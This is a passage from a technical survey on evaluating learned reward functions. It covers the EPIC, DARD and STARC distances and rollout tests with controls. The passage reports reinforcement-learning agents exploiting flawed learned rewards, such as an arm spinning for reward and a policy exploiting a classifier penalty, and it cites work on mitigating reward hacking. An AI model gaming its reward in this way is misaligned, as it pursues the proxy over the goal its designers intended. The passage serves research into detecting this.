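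The other alternative is to search all the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the one nearest to the other reward. The distance to that version would be a sensible measure if the search always found it. In practice, a neural network has to represent the potential, and gradient descent often fails to find the best one. The estimated distance between the same two equivalent point-mass rewards was 0.58 instead of 0. On more complex robots, the estimates often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1. The distance can also depend on which of the two rewards the search adjusts.

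### What the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, then

$$G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16K\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{EPIC}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The coverage constant $K$ measures how well that distribution covers the transitions made by the two optimal policies. It must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy makes a transition that never occurs there, no finite $K$ is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

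The proof scales both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1, after which they differ by at most $2D$ on average over transitions from the coverage distribution. A policy can encounter these differences at most $K$ times as often as they occur under that distribution, so its returns under the two rewards differ by at most $2KD/(1-\gamma)$. Regret involves two policies, which doubles this bound. Converting back to the original scale multiplies it by up to $4\|R\|_2$, which gives the factor of 16.

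A bound is useful only if it is lower than the largest possible regret. If rewards lie between $-\|R\|_\infty$ and $\|R\|_\infty$, where $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward, then returns can differ by at most $2\|R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. The bound improves on this only when

$$D_{EPIC} < \frac{\|R\|_\infty}{8K\|R\|_2}$$

If the two norms are equal, the threshold is $1/(8K)$. Even with $K = 1$, its lowest possible value, the correlation must be above 0.97. The 3×3 grid with five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution is uniform over these, an agent that reaches a goal and stays there repeats one transition with probability 1/405 under that distribution, so $K$ is 405. The distance must then be below about 0.0003 for the bound to rule anything out. The threshold is higher for a reward that is usually zero, since $\|R\|_2$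 is then well below the maximum, but on the line the increase is only a factor of about 4.5.

So in realistic tasks, the bound rarely guarantees that a learned reward will lead to low regret. It does show that regret must shrink to zero as the distance does. It also holds in any environment with the same states and actions, including one not yet built, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the optimal policies would do there. Experiments are needed to determine whether moderate distances predict anything.

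### The PointMaze experiment

In PointMaze, a simulated point mass must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for this task from data generated using the true reward. They fitted one directly to true reward values (regression) and one to comparisons of short clips (preferences). They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to imitate an expert and a reward to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. One of these rewards depended only on the state, and the other on the state and action.

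The researchers measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: random behaviour, expert behaviour, and a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% chance at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved, where policies from the original maze would have run into it. The returns below are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

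| Reward | Distance × 1000, random | Distance × 1000, expert | Distance × 1000, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
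| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those within a distance of 0.1 from the true reward trained good policies in both mazes, and those more than 0.4 away trained poor ones. The order of the four by distance was the same under all three coverage distributions. The distance and the regret also rose and fell together during reward training.

The distance did not correctly rank the two good rewards in the changed maze. The regression reward was always closer to the true reward, but policies trained on the preference reward did better there, and even beat policies trained on the true reward. The 95% intervals don't overlap. A learned reward can't describe the goal better than the true reward, so the preference reward was probably easier for the learning algorithm to optimise. EPIC is designed not to measure this kind of difference.

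The adversarial rewards show why transitions outside the best path matter. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, close to the expert's level, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. The rewards were apparently adequate for the transitions that the jointly trained policies made, but not for those that a new policy makes early in training.

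### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed the reward function Mirage to make their own distance fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal. The false goal is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, and away from the expert's route.

Under expert behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself, because the expert never goes near the false goal. Under random behaviour the distance is 0.017, which would rank Mirage above all the learned rewards. That estimate is also unstable (95% interval 0.003 to 0.035) because it depends on the few random episodes that reach the false goal. Under the mixture of expert and random behaviour the distance is 0.397, because expert steps move the mass around the wall and random steps then take it off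 the expert's route. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward.

An EPIC distance depends on both the reward and the coverage distribution, and should be reported with both. If the distance rises sharply when the coverage widens, the added transitions are worth examining. A small distance measured only under expert behaviour gives almost no information about whether the learned reward is wrongly high elsewhere.

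Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. In one test, random movement stayed inside a 0.09 by 0.09 square that did not contain the goal. The regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, higher than the 0.558 of the adversarial reward that had trained the worst policies. The true reward hardly varies inside such a small area, so small errors dominate the correlation. Very broad coverage is also a problem, because combining states at random puts much of the weight on transitions that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering everything plausible and leaving out the rest, which also keeps $K$ small.

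### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions even when the coverage distribution is sensible, because the averages in its canonical form pair every state with every other. On the line, where the mass can move at most 0.4 m per step, 64% of random pairs of positions between −1 m and 1 m are too far apart for one move. A hand-written reward gives meaningful values for these jumps, but a learned reward may not, because its training data contained nothing like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

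Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) samples the next states from a model of how the environment responds to actions. If $m_T(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and ending up where the model predicts, the transformed reward is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S',A,S'')]$$

In the last term, $S'$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one that it could reach from $s'$ in one step. Shaping cancels as before, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. Only this term can still involve impossible transitions, because the agent may not be able to get from $S'$ to $S''$ in one step. For the move from 1 m to 0.6 m, $S'$ and $S''$ can be up to 1.2 m apart, which is three times the longest possible move.

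Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. The reward named Feasibility in the table equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The researchers trained the "shuffled" regression reward on randomly paired states and next states, the kind of transition that EPIC uses. Returns are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

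| Reward | EPIC × 1000, random | EPIC × 1000, expert | DARD × 1000, random | DARD × 1000, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 529 | 221 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled | 27.3 | 60.8 | 30.9 | 130 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 182 | 175 | 49.7 | 184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 165 | 170 | 63.5 | 251 | 32.8 |

Under EPIC, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. Given the standard errors, the two EPIC distances are too close to rank with confidence, but a useful measure should separate these rewards clearly. DARD ranked them correctly under both coverage distributions. The shuffled reward, which was learned by regression with training on impossible transitions, supports the explanation.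 Its EPIC distance under random behaviour was only 0.027, compared with 0.182 for regression without that training.

The gap was larger in a second task, in which an agent steers towards a goal among bouncing balls. The regression reward trained policies as good as those trained on the shaped true reward, but its EPIC distance was 0.69 under random behaviour, compared with a DARD distance of 0.03. The task favoured DARD because the researchers deliberately gave the reward network features that would go wrong on impossible transitions. Replacing the exact model of the environment with a learned one made little difference in most cases, although in Reacher it lowered some distances under expert behaviour.

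DARD fails when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward. Subtracting local averages then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise in the learned reward. In PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues found DARD distances of 0.195 and 0.480 for a regression reward whose EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. They had lengthened the time steps in Reacher for the same reason.

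The choice between the two distances also depends on whether the environment will change. DARD assumes that it won't. If someone later removes a wall or gives the robot a faster motor, some transitions that were impossible become possible. EPIC already takes these transitions into account, but its result is only as reliable as the learned reward is on transitions absent from the reward's training data.

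### STARC: bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from another harmless change that EPIC doesn't cancel. Reward can be redistributed among the next states an action might lead to, as long as its expected value stays the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same expected value as 2 for one and 0 for the other, so no policy's expected return changes. In an environment without randomness, rewards on impossible transitions can take any value for the same reason. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by no more than shaping, positive scaling and this redistribution.

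STARC stands for STAndardised Reward Comparison, and it is a family of distances with a common recipe:

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward $R$ with a version $c(R)$ that removes both shaping and redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide $c(R)$ by its size under some norm $n$, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. *Compare.* Measure the distance between the two results, for example as the square root of the sum of squared differences.

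The most practical way to canonicalise uses the value function $V_\pi$ of some fixed policy $\pi$, calculated separately for each reward:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V_\pi(s) + \gamma V_\pi(S')\right]$$

The average is over the states to which action $a$ actually leads. The result is the advantage of $a$ under $\pi$, which is how much better it is to take $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ throughout. On the line, let $\pi$ be the policy of standing still. The move from 0.3 m to the goal then has a canonical reward of 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Shaping with $-|x|$ raises both the reward for this move and the value of standing at 0.3 m from 0 to 0.3, so the canonical reward is still 0.3 − 0.3 + 9 = 9. Any fixed policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards.

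Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance $d$ bounds regret from above. Take any two policies for which the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The true return lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then satisfies

$$G_R(\pi_1) - G_R(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi G_R(\pi) - \min_\pi G_R(\pi)\right)d(R,\hat R)$$

They also proved that for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least $L$ times the same range times the distance. $U$ and $L$ are positive numbers that depend on the environment and the choice of norms, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and a distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

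The worst case covers any switch between policies that increases the return under the learned reward, including a switch between two mediocre policies, so the standard is stricter than regret between optimal policies. For example, the reward $-|x|$ leads a fully trained mass to the goal, but it can mislead during training. Suppose the mass starts at 0. One policy moves back and forth between 0 and 0.4 m, and another moves to 6 cm and stays there, just outside the goal zone. The parked policy has a higher return than the moving one under $-|x|$ (−0.54 compared with −1.89) but a lower return under the true reward (1.00 compared with 5.26). Switching to the parked policy loses 47% of the range of possible true returns, so the STARC distance between these rewards can't be zero.

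### The case against the earlier distances

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's regret bound should not be relative to $\|R\|_2$, which can be very large even when all policies earn similar returns, for instance if all the large rewards are on transitions that never happen. A loss that is small relative to $\|R\|_2$ could then be nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. They proved that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret relative to the range of achievable returns, whatever the environment. It gives no lower bound either. For example, the Feasibility reward had an EPIC distance of 0.53 from another reward, even though both rank all policies in Reacher in the same order. They add that some of EPIC's theoretical results require the averages and the correlation to use the same distribution, which the original definition did not specify.

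They object that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD, and that its transformed reward isn't a shaped version of the original, so it may not rank policies the same way. DARD can also still depend on the rewards for impossible transitions. In a three-state example where the agent can only move in a circle, two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between them is above zero, although they are equivalent in practice.

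To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, and calculated regret between optimal policies for 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. A STARC distance with the same norms reached 0.856, and changing the norms to sums of absolute values raised this to 0.873. Canonicalising with a value function gave a higher correlation than EPIC's canonical form for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. The choice of norm can matter even more, and EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 with one pair of norms based on the largest difference. The rewards were random and every quantity could be calculated, so the test doesn't show how the distances perform on learned rewards with unreliable values.

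*STARC* (Skalse, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that nobody can improve on these distances without giving up some of their desirable properties. This follows from a proof that any two distances with both bounds agree to within constant factors. Those constants can be large, so two STARC distances may rank the same learned rewards differently. Neither distance gives a numerical limit on regret unless someone calculates $U$ for the environment.

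### SecondPeak and the problem of noise

Large environments add estimation error because a neural network has to learn the value function and sampling replaces the exact sums. Skalse and colleagues tested this on Reacher by estimating the distance between the true reward and each of four hand-made rewards. With the norms they used, the exact distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites.

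| Reward | What it does | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| PotentialShaped | True reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| SecondPeak | Also rewards closeness to a second target, with less weight | 1.257 |
| Random | Random weighted sum of the inputs | 1.378 |
| Negative | True reward with the sign reversed | 1.706 |

The rewards are in the expected order, but the distances are far off. PotentialShaped should have a distance of exactly 0 but came out at about 0.9. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, that is 0.60, when it should be 1. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute differences, so errors can't cancel and noise always increases the distance. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards. However, SecondPeak, which still gives the real target more weight, ended up much nearer to the random reward than to the shaped one, and noise may hide smaller differences.

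A shaped copy of the true reward makes a good control for these measurements. Its correct distance is zero, so any other result is estimation error, and a learned reward with about the same measured distance can't be distinguished from a perfect one. In PointMaze, the true reward's estimated EPIC distance from itself was below 0.0001, so the distances of 0.03 to 0.9 measured there were not noise.

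### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside benchmarks there is nothing to measure the distance to, but distances between learned rewards can still help. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy reward $P$ on a large set of human data and comparing cheaper rewards with it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the unknown distance from a learned reward to the truth has a limit:

$$D(\hat R, R) \le D(\hat R, P) + D(P, R)$$

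If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, the triangle inequality places a learned reward that is 0.10 from the proxy between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward. A second learned reward, 0.18 from the proxy, is between 0.13 and 0.23 from the true reward. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the proxy which learned reward is closer to the true one. We can tell only when their distances from the proxy differ by more than twice the proxy's maximum error, which here is 0.10.

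However, someone has to know that error. If the true reward exists but is slow to evaluate, for example because each value requires a long simulation or an expert's time, they can check the proxy against a limited number of true values. If the true reward exists only as people's preferences, they can only guess the error.

Clustering doesn't need a proxy. The evaluator learns several rewards with different methods or data, measures the distance between each pair, and looks for groups of similar rewards. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger group is more likely to be right, because several methods produced similar rewards. Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion, since if two rewards are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward.

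Clustering would have worked for the learned rewards in PointMaze. By the triangle inequality, the regression and preference rewards are at most 0.083 apart under the mixture, while the two adversarial rewards are at least 0.49 from each other and at least 0.34 from either of the others. An evaluator without the true reward would have seen two outliers and one close pair, and the close pair trained good policies. But both rewards in that pair had learned from error-free labels generated by the same true reward. Human labels can contain shared mistakes, for example when a camera angle makes a near miss look like a success, and rewards that learn the same mistake will also agree. Coverage matters too, because Mirage would have joined the good cluster under expert behaviour alone.

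## Training a policy on the learned reward

A distance measures how much two reward functions differ, but people usually want to know what an agent will do when it maximises one of them. The most direct way to find out is the rollout method, which is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues trace this method to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. It requires only a way to judge the result, such as counting how often a robot opens a drawer, so it can be used without a formula for the true reward.

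### The method and its controls

A careful test has six steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that it can't adapt to the policy.
2. Train a new policy on it from random initial parameters, with a fixed algorithm and a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure the policy's true return or success rate in separate test episodes.
4. Train a control policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget. If nobody can write the true reward down, a signal that the agent receives only on success can take its place.
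5. Train another control on a reward with no information in it, such as zero everywhere.
6. Repeat all of this with several random seeds, including the learning of the reward.

If the true-reward control is close to optimal, the learned reward's regret is approximately the control's true return minus the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward. The zero-reward control shows how well a policy does without any reward signal.

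Reward learning can succeed with one seed and fail completely with another. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this in small grid tasks. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents went straight to the goal and stopped there, calm water predicts success, and the learned reward may favor standing still anywhere. Over five seeds, the learning methods differed mainly in how often they produced a reward for the wrong goal. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method had a mean return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, while a method that chose its comparisons more carefully had a mean of 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The mean of 8.7 is probably not typical of either the successful seeds or the failed ones, so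 an evaluator should report the return for every seed.

Repeating policy training takes a lot of compute. In its main simulated comparison, *Event2Reward* covers 40 tasks, four reward conditions and five seeds, for a total of 800 training runs and about 360 million steps. Even so, all five seeds used the same trained reward models, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from learning the reward again.

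### When the result misleads

A false negative occurs when the learned reward is good but the algorithm fails to optimise it, which can happen on a long line even with the true reward. The true-reward control detects this problem, because if the control also fails, the bad result is weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) show in *Goodhart in the Planner* how much difference the control can make. They used a planner instead of training a policy, but the same logic applies. At every step, the planner simulates 256 action sequences, each 20 steps long, that randomly vary what a policy cloned from recorded behaviour would do. It scores the sequences with the reward and executes the first action of their weighted average.

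| Task | Cloned policy alone | Planning with the true reward | Planning with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 980 | 262 |
| Hopper | 502 | 396 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer (human labels) | 898 | 1,090 | 216 |

On Hopper, planning with the learned reward lowered the true return from 502 to 356, but most of this loss came from the planner. Planning with the true reward was nearly as bad, because the robot often fell over after the planner's 20-step horizon. Gentler planning, which spreads the weight over more of the sequences, raised the true-reward result to 575. On the drawer task, planning with the learned reward left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although this reward had an accuracy of 97% on held-out pairs. Planning with the true reward did well, so the learned reward was responsible for the failure.

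A false positive occurs when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour, like the reward that swapped B and C while the agent could still reach A. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found examples in grid worlds. One learned reward differed greatly from the true reward on hand-made transitions, yet policies trained on the two rewards had almost identical returns. The learned reward would have failed in a modified version of the environment.

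False positives are especially common in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns only from fixed recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced every reward in existing datasets with zero or a constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on the true rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports good policies even from negated rewards. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the recordings don't cover, so they keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, which is enough to produce a good policy if most of that behaviour is good.

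On some offline datasets, training with any reward produces a good policy, so a good policy is not evidence that the learned reward is accurate. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first screens each dataset by training policies on zero, random and negated rewards and confirming that they perform worse.

### High accuracy and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) showed that a learned reward can do well on held-out comparisons and still train bad policies. The experiments used three simulated tasks: Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target; Feeding, where a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, where a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

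For each task, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories of widely varying quality. They collected 324 trajectories, formed all 52,326 possible pairs, and used the true reward to label each pair without error. The reward network's inputs contained all the necessary information. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The researchers then trained policies for a million steps on the learned reward and on the true one, with three seeds each.

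| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned-reward policy | Success, true-reward policy | True return, learned-reward policy | True return, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could, and the scratching robot waved its arm. More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but the rate in Itch Scratching never got above about 1%.

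The accuracy of a learned reward is still relevant to policy performance. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained policies on learned rewards in four control tasks, with 5,000 comparisons and five runs per configuration. A method that generally made the rewards more accurate also improved the policies. But Tien and colleagues showed that high accuracy isn't enough to ensure a good policy, even with many clean labels.

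### Is the reward or the algorithm at fault?

True return alone can't show whether the algorithm or the learned reward is at fault, so Tien and colleagues also scored each policy with the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the policy that reached the target scored 3.4. The corresponding scores were 277.2 and 124.0 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. In all three tasks, the algorithm had found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, so the fault was in the reward.

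Call the policy trained on the learned reward P and the true-reward control T. Scoring both policies under both rewards gives four possible cases.

| Under the learned reward | Under the true reward | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P scores at least as high as T | P does about as well as T | The reward works in this environment | Rewarding closeness to the goal on the line |
| P scores higher than T | P does worse | The reward is wrong | Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching |
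| P scores lower than T | P does worse | The algorithm failed to optimise the reward | HalfCheetah with 52,326 pairs |
| P scores lower than T | P does as well or better | P is good for some reason other than the reward | An offline policy trained on a negated reward that beats its control |

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward learned from 780 pairs wrongly scored its own policy above the control, 1,608 to 1,101. The policy's true return was only 1,627, while the control's was 3,447. With 52,326 pairs, the learned reward correctly scored the control higher, 816 to 191, but the policy's true return fell to 1,237. Tien and colleagues blame the training for this drop and expect that better-tuned training on the same reward would work. Someone who compared only the true returns would conclude that more data had made the reward worse.

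Neither diagnosis is conclusive. When the learned reward scores a bad policy above a good one, some other good policy might still score higher than both, and a stronger algorithm might find it. The reward can also be part of the problem when the algorithm seems to have failed. On HalfCheetah, for example, the same algorithm with the same budget reached 3,447 when trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was at least harder to optimise.

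Bakshi and Bose found both patterns on the drawer task. With 500 comparisons labelled by a program, harder planning raised the learned score of the behaviour while its true return fell, which is what a wrong reward produces. With 300 comparisons labelled by a person, both the learned score and the true return fell. This second result looks like a failure of the planner, although the same planner did well with the true reward. Bakshi and Bose think the planner was choosing plans that looked good when it made them but no longer did when it replanned at the next step.

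They traced the problem to 55 pairs that the person had been unable to tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return and trained a new reward, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. But when they dropped the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest by true return, the robot never opened the drawer. The planner depended on the order of nearly equal attempts, which people find hard to judge.

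### How the rewards went wrong

In Feeding, the reward network received the position of the spoon relative to the mouth as separate coordinates. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller coordinate along that direction almost always meant the spoon was closer. The network learned to reward a low signed difference instead of a low absolute one. Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head therefore raised the reward.

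The same error can occur on the line when every recorded attempt starts to the right of the goal and never crosses it. The rewards $-x$ and $-|x|$ are then identical on all the data, and both can score 100% on held-out pairs. But an agent trained on $-x$ passes the goal and keeps going left.

Tien and colleagues found these errors with gradient saliency maps. They recorded a trajectory from the trained policy and calculated, at each time step $t$, how much the learned reward would change with each input $x_i$:

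$$g_i(t) = \frac{\partial \hat R(s_t, a_t)}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope of $-|x|$ is −1 to the right of the goal and +1 to the left, while the slope of $-x$ is −1 everywhere. The slope of a correct Feeding reward would also change sign as the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward's slope stayed nearly constant.

A small slope can matter if the input varies a lot, so the researchers also mapped how widely each input ranged over the trajectory. An input with a slope of 0.1 that varies by 100 can change the reward by 10, while one with a slope of 1 that varies by 2 can change it by only 2. In Reacher, the slope for the arm's angular velocity was slightly positive because fast movement happened to correlate with high reward in the data. Spinning pushed this input far beyond its usual range and earned the arm more reward than reaching the target could.

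A saliency map describes the learned reward only along the trajectory used to compute it. If the spoon never passes the mouth in that trajectory, the map for the Feeding task looks right despite the error in the reward. That is a good reason to train a policy before drawing the map, because the policy finds the states where the error raises the reward.

**Irrelevant inputs.** The true Reacher reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the network also received joint angles and angular velocities. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, where the faulty input was one that the true reward uses. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem differently,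 by having people state a reason for each choice. Training then ties the preference to that reason instead of to other differences between the two clips.

**Missing inputs.** In another Feeding experiment, a policy trained on a learned reward with all the relevant inputs succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the food from the reward network, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task, since a policy that also couldn't observe the food succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

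### How far training leaves the data behind

To measure the shift, Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from the reward's training data and 50 from the trained policy. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between them, summed over both directions. In Itch Scratching, the divergence was 18.7 with the irrelevant inputs and 8.6 without them. In Feeding, hiding the food raised it from 4.7 to 45.7.

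The researchers used EPIC distance from the true reward to compare a Feeding reward learned from perfect labels with one learned from labels that contained random mistakes.

| Transitions used for the comparison | Distance, perfect labels | Distance, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward's training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| From policy training | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward with noisy labels looks better on the training data but is worse on the transitions that occur during policy training. An evaluator would need those transitions to choose correctly, which nobody has until a policy has trained on the reward.

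Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy near the data by subtracting a penalty whenever their classifier judged that the policy had left it. This made the results worse, and the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well. They also tried collecting new labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward's test error stayed very low.

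Others have had more success with labels on the policy's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on trajectories from the planner, which raised the planner's return on the drawer task from 504 to 834. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use such labels to correct a hand-written reward. They train a policy on the reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a safe reference policy, learn a correction to the reward, and repeat. Where the reward ranks two trajectories differently from the person, the correction mostly lowers the score of the trajectory the person rejected instead of raising the score of the one they preferred. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this required far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

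### Why the policy should be new

Many methods train a policy and a reward together. The policy produces behaviour, people compare examples of it, their comparisons improve the reward, and the policy trains on the improved reward. This policy's performance may not show how good the final reward is, because the policy trained on a whole series of rewards and may have learned its skills from earlier versions. The final reward only has to be accurate near the behaviour that this policy has already reached, while a new policy starts from random movements and needs guidance from there.

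In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained policies on HalfCheetah jointly with rewards learned from comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the joint policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each. Longer joint training improved the joint policies but made the new ones worse, so an evaluator who looked only at the joint policies would have picked a setting whose rewards were worse for training new policies.

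The likely reason is that a joint policy that trains for longer becomes good early, so most of the comparisons are between two good clips. The reward then learns little about the difference between bad and mediocre movement, and a new policy can produce only those two kinds at first. McKinney and colleagues didn't see the same trend in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

In another grid world, where an agent should stay in the inner of two rooms, they compared single reward networks with averages of five. The joint policies did equally well with either, but new policies trained on a single network were erratic, and many earned almost nothing, because the network gave falsely high rewards in the outer room, where there was little data. With an average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the joint one.

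The adversarial rewards in PointMaze failed in the same way. Their joint policies did well, but new policies trained on them did badly. A reward can also produce a bad joint policy and a good new one. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards for routing ships through the Arctic. With one adversarial method, PEMIRL, the joint policy reached only 4.2% of unfamiliar destinations, compared with 8.9% for a random policy. A new policy trained on the same frozen reward reached 59.2%, so judging the reward by its joint policy would have been a serious false negative.

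The shipping study also compared PEMIRL with GAIL, a method for imitating behaviour that isn't designed to recover a reward. New policies trained on the frozen output of GAIL's classifier reached 61.7% of destinations, about as many as with PEMIRL. Reaching the destination is therefore weak evidence that PEMIRL recovered what mattered to the ships' operators, especially as its policies took less direct routes.

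### Rewards that guide learning

Researchers now often combine the rollout method with static tests. For example, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains a new policy on each recovered reward in PointMaze and a simulated kitchen, and correlates the recovered reward with the true reward on the same samples.

*Event2Reward* (October 2026) uses a different version of the test, because its learned progress score only adds a shaping term to the environment's success reward. Shaping doesn't change which policies are best, so a bad score can slow learning but can't make a wrong goal optimal. The experiments therefore show whether the score is useful guidance. Testing whether it could define the task by itself would require training without the success reward.

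Across 40 simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, average success was 44.4% with the success signal alone and 62.5% with Event2Reward's score added. The true-reward control is not an upper limit here, because a reward that arrives only on success gives the robot little to learn from within a fixed budget. Extra guidance can also hurt, as on one group of ten tasks where adding Robometer's score lowered success from 66.4% to 56.4%. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward raised average success from 23.3% to 60.0% on three insertion tasks and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three object-handling tasks.

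The ablations are more informative about evaluation because they vary only the reward's training. All the learned scores except Robometer, which the researchers used as released, started from the same model, trained on progress labels (positions in time within successful recordings). Some versions then also learned from *event relations*. Annotators mark where a robot drops something, stalls or recovers, and the model learns, for example, to give a lower score after a drop than before it. Another version learned from preferences between whole successful and failed attempts, using the same additional recordings. The table gives averages over four tasks and five seeds.

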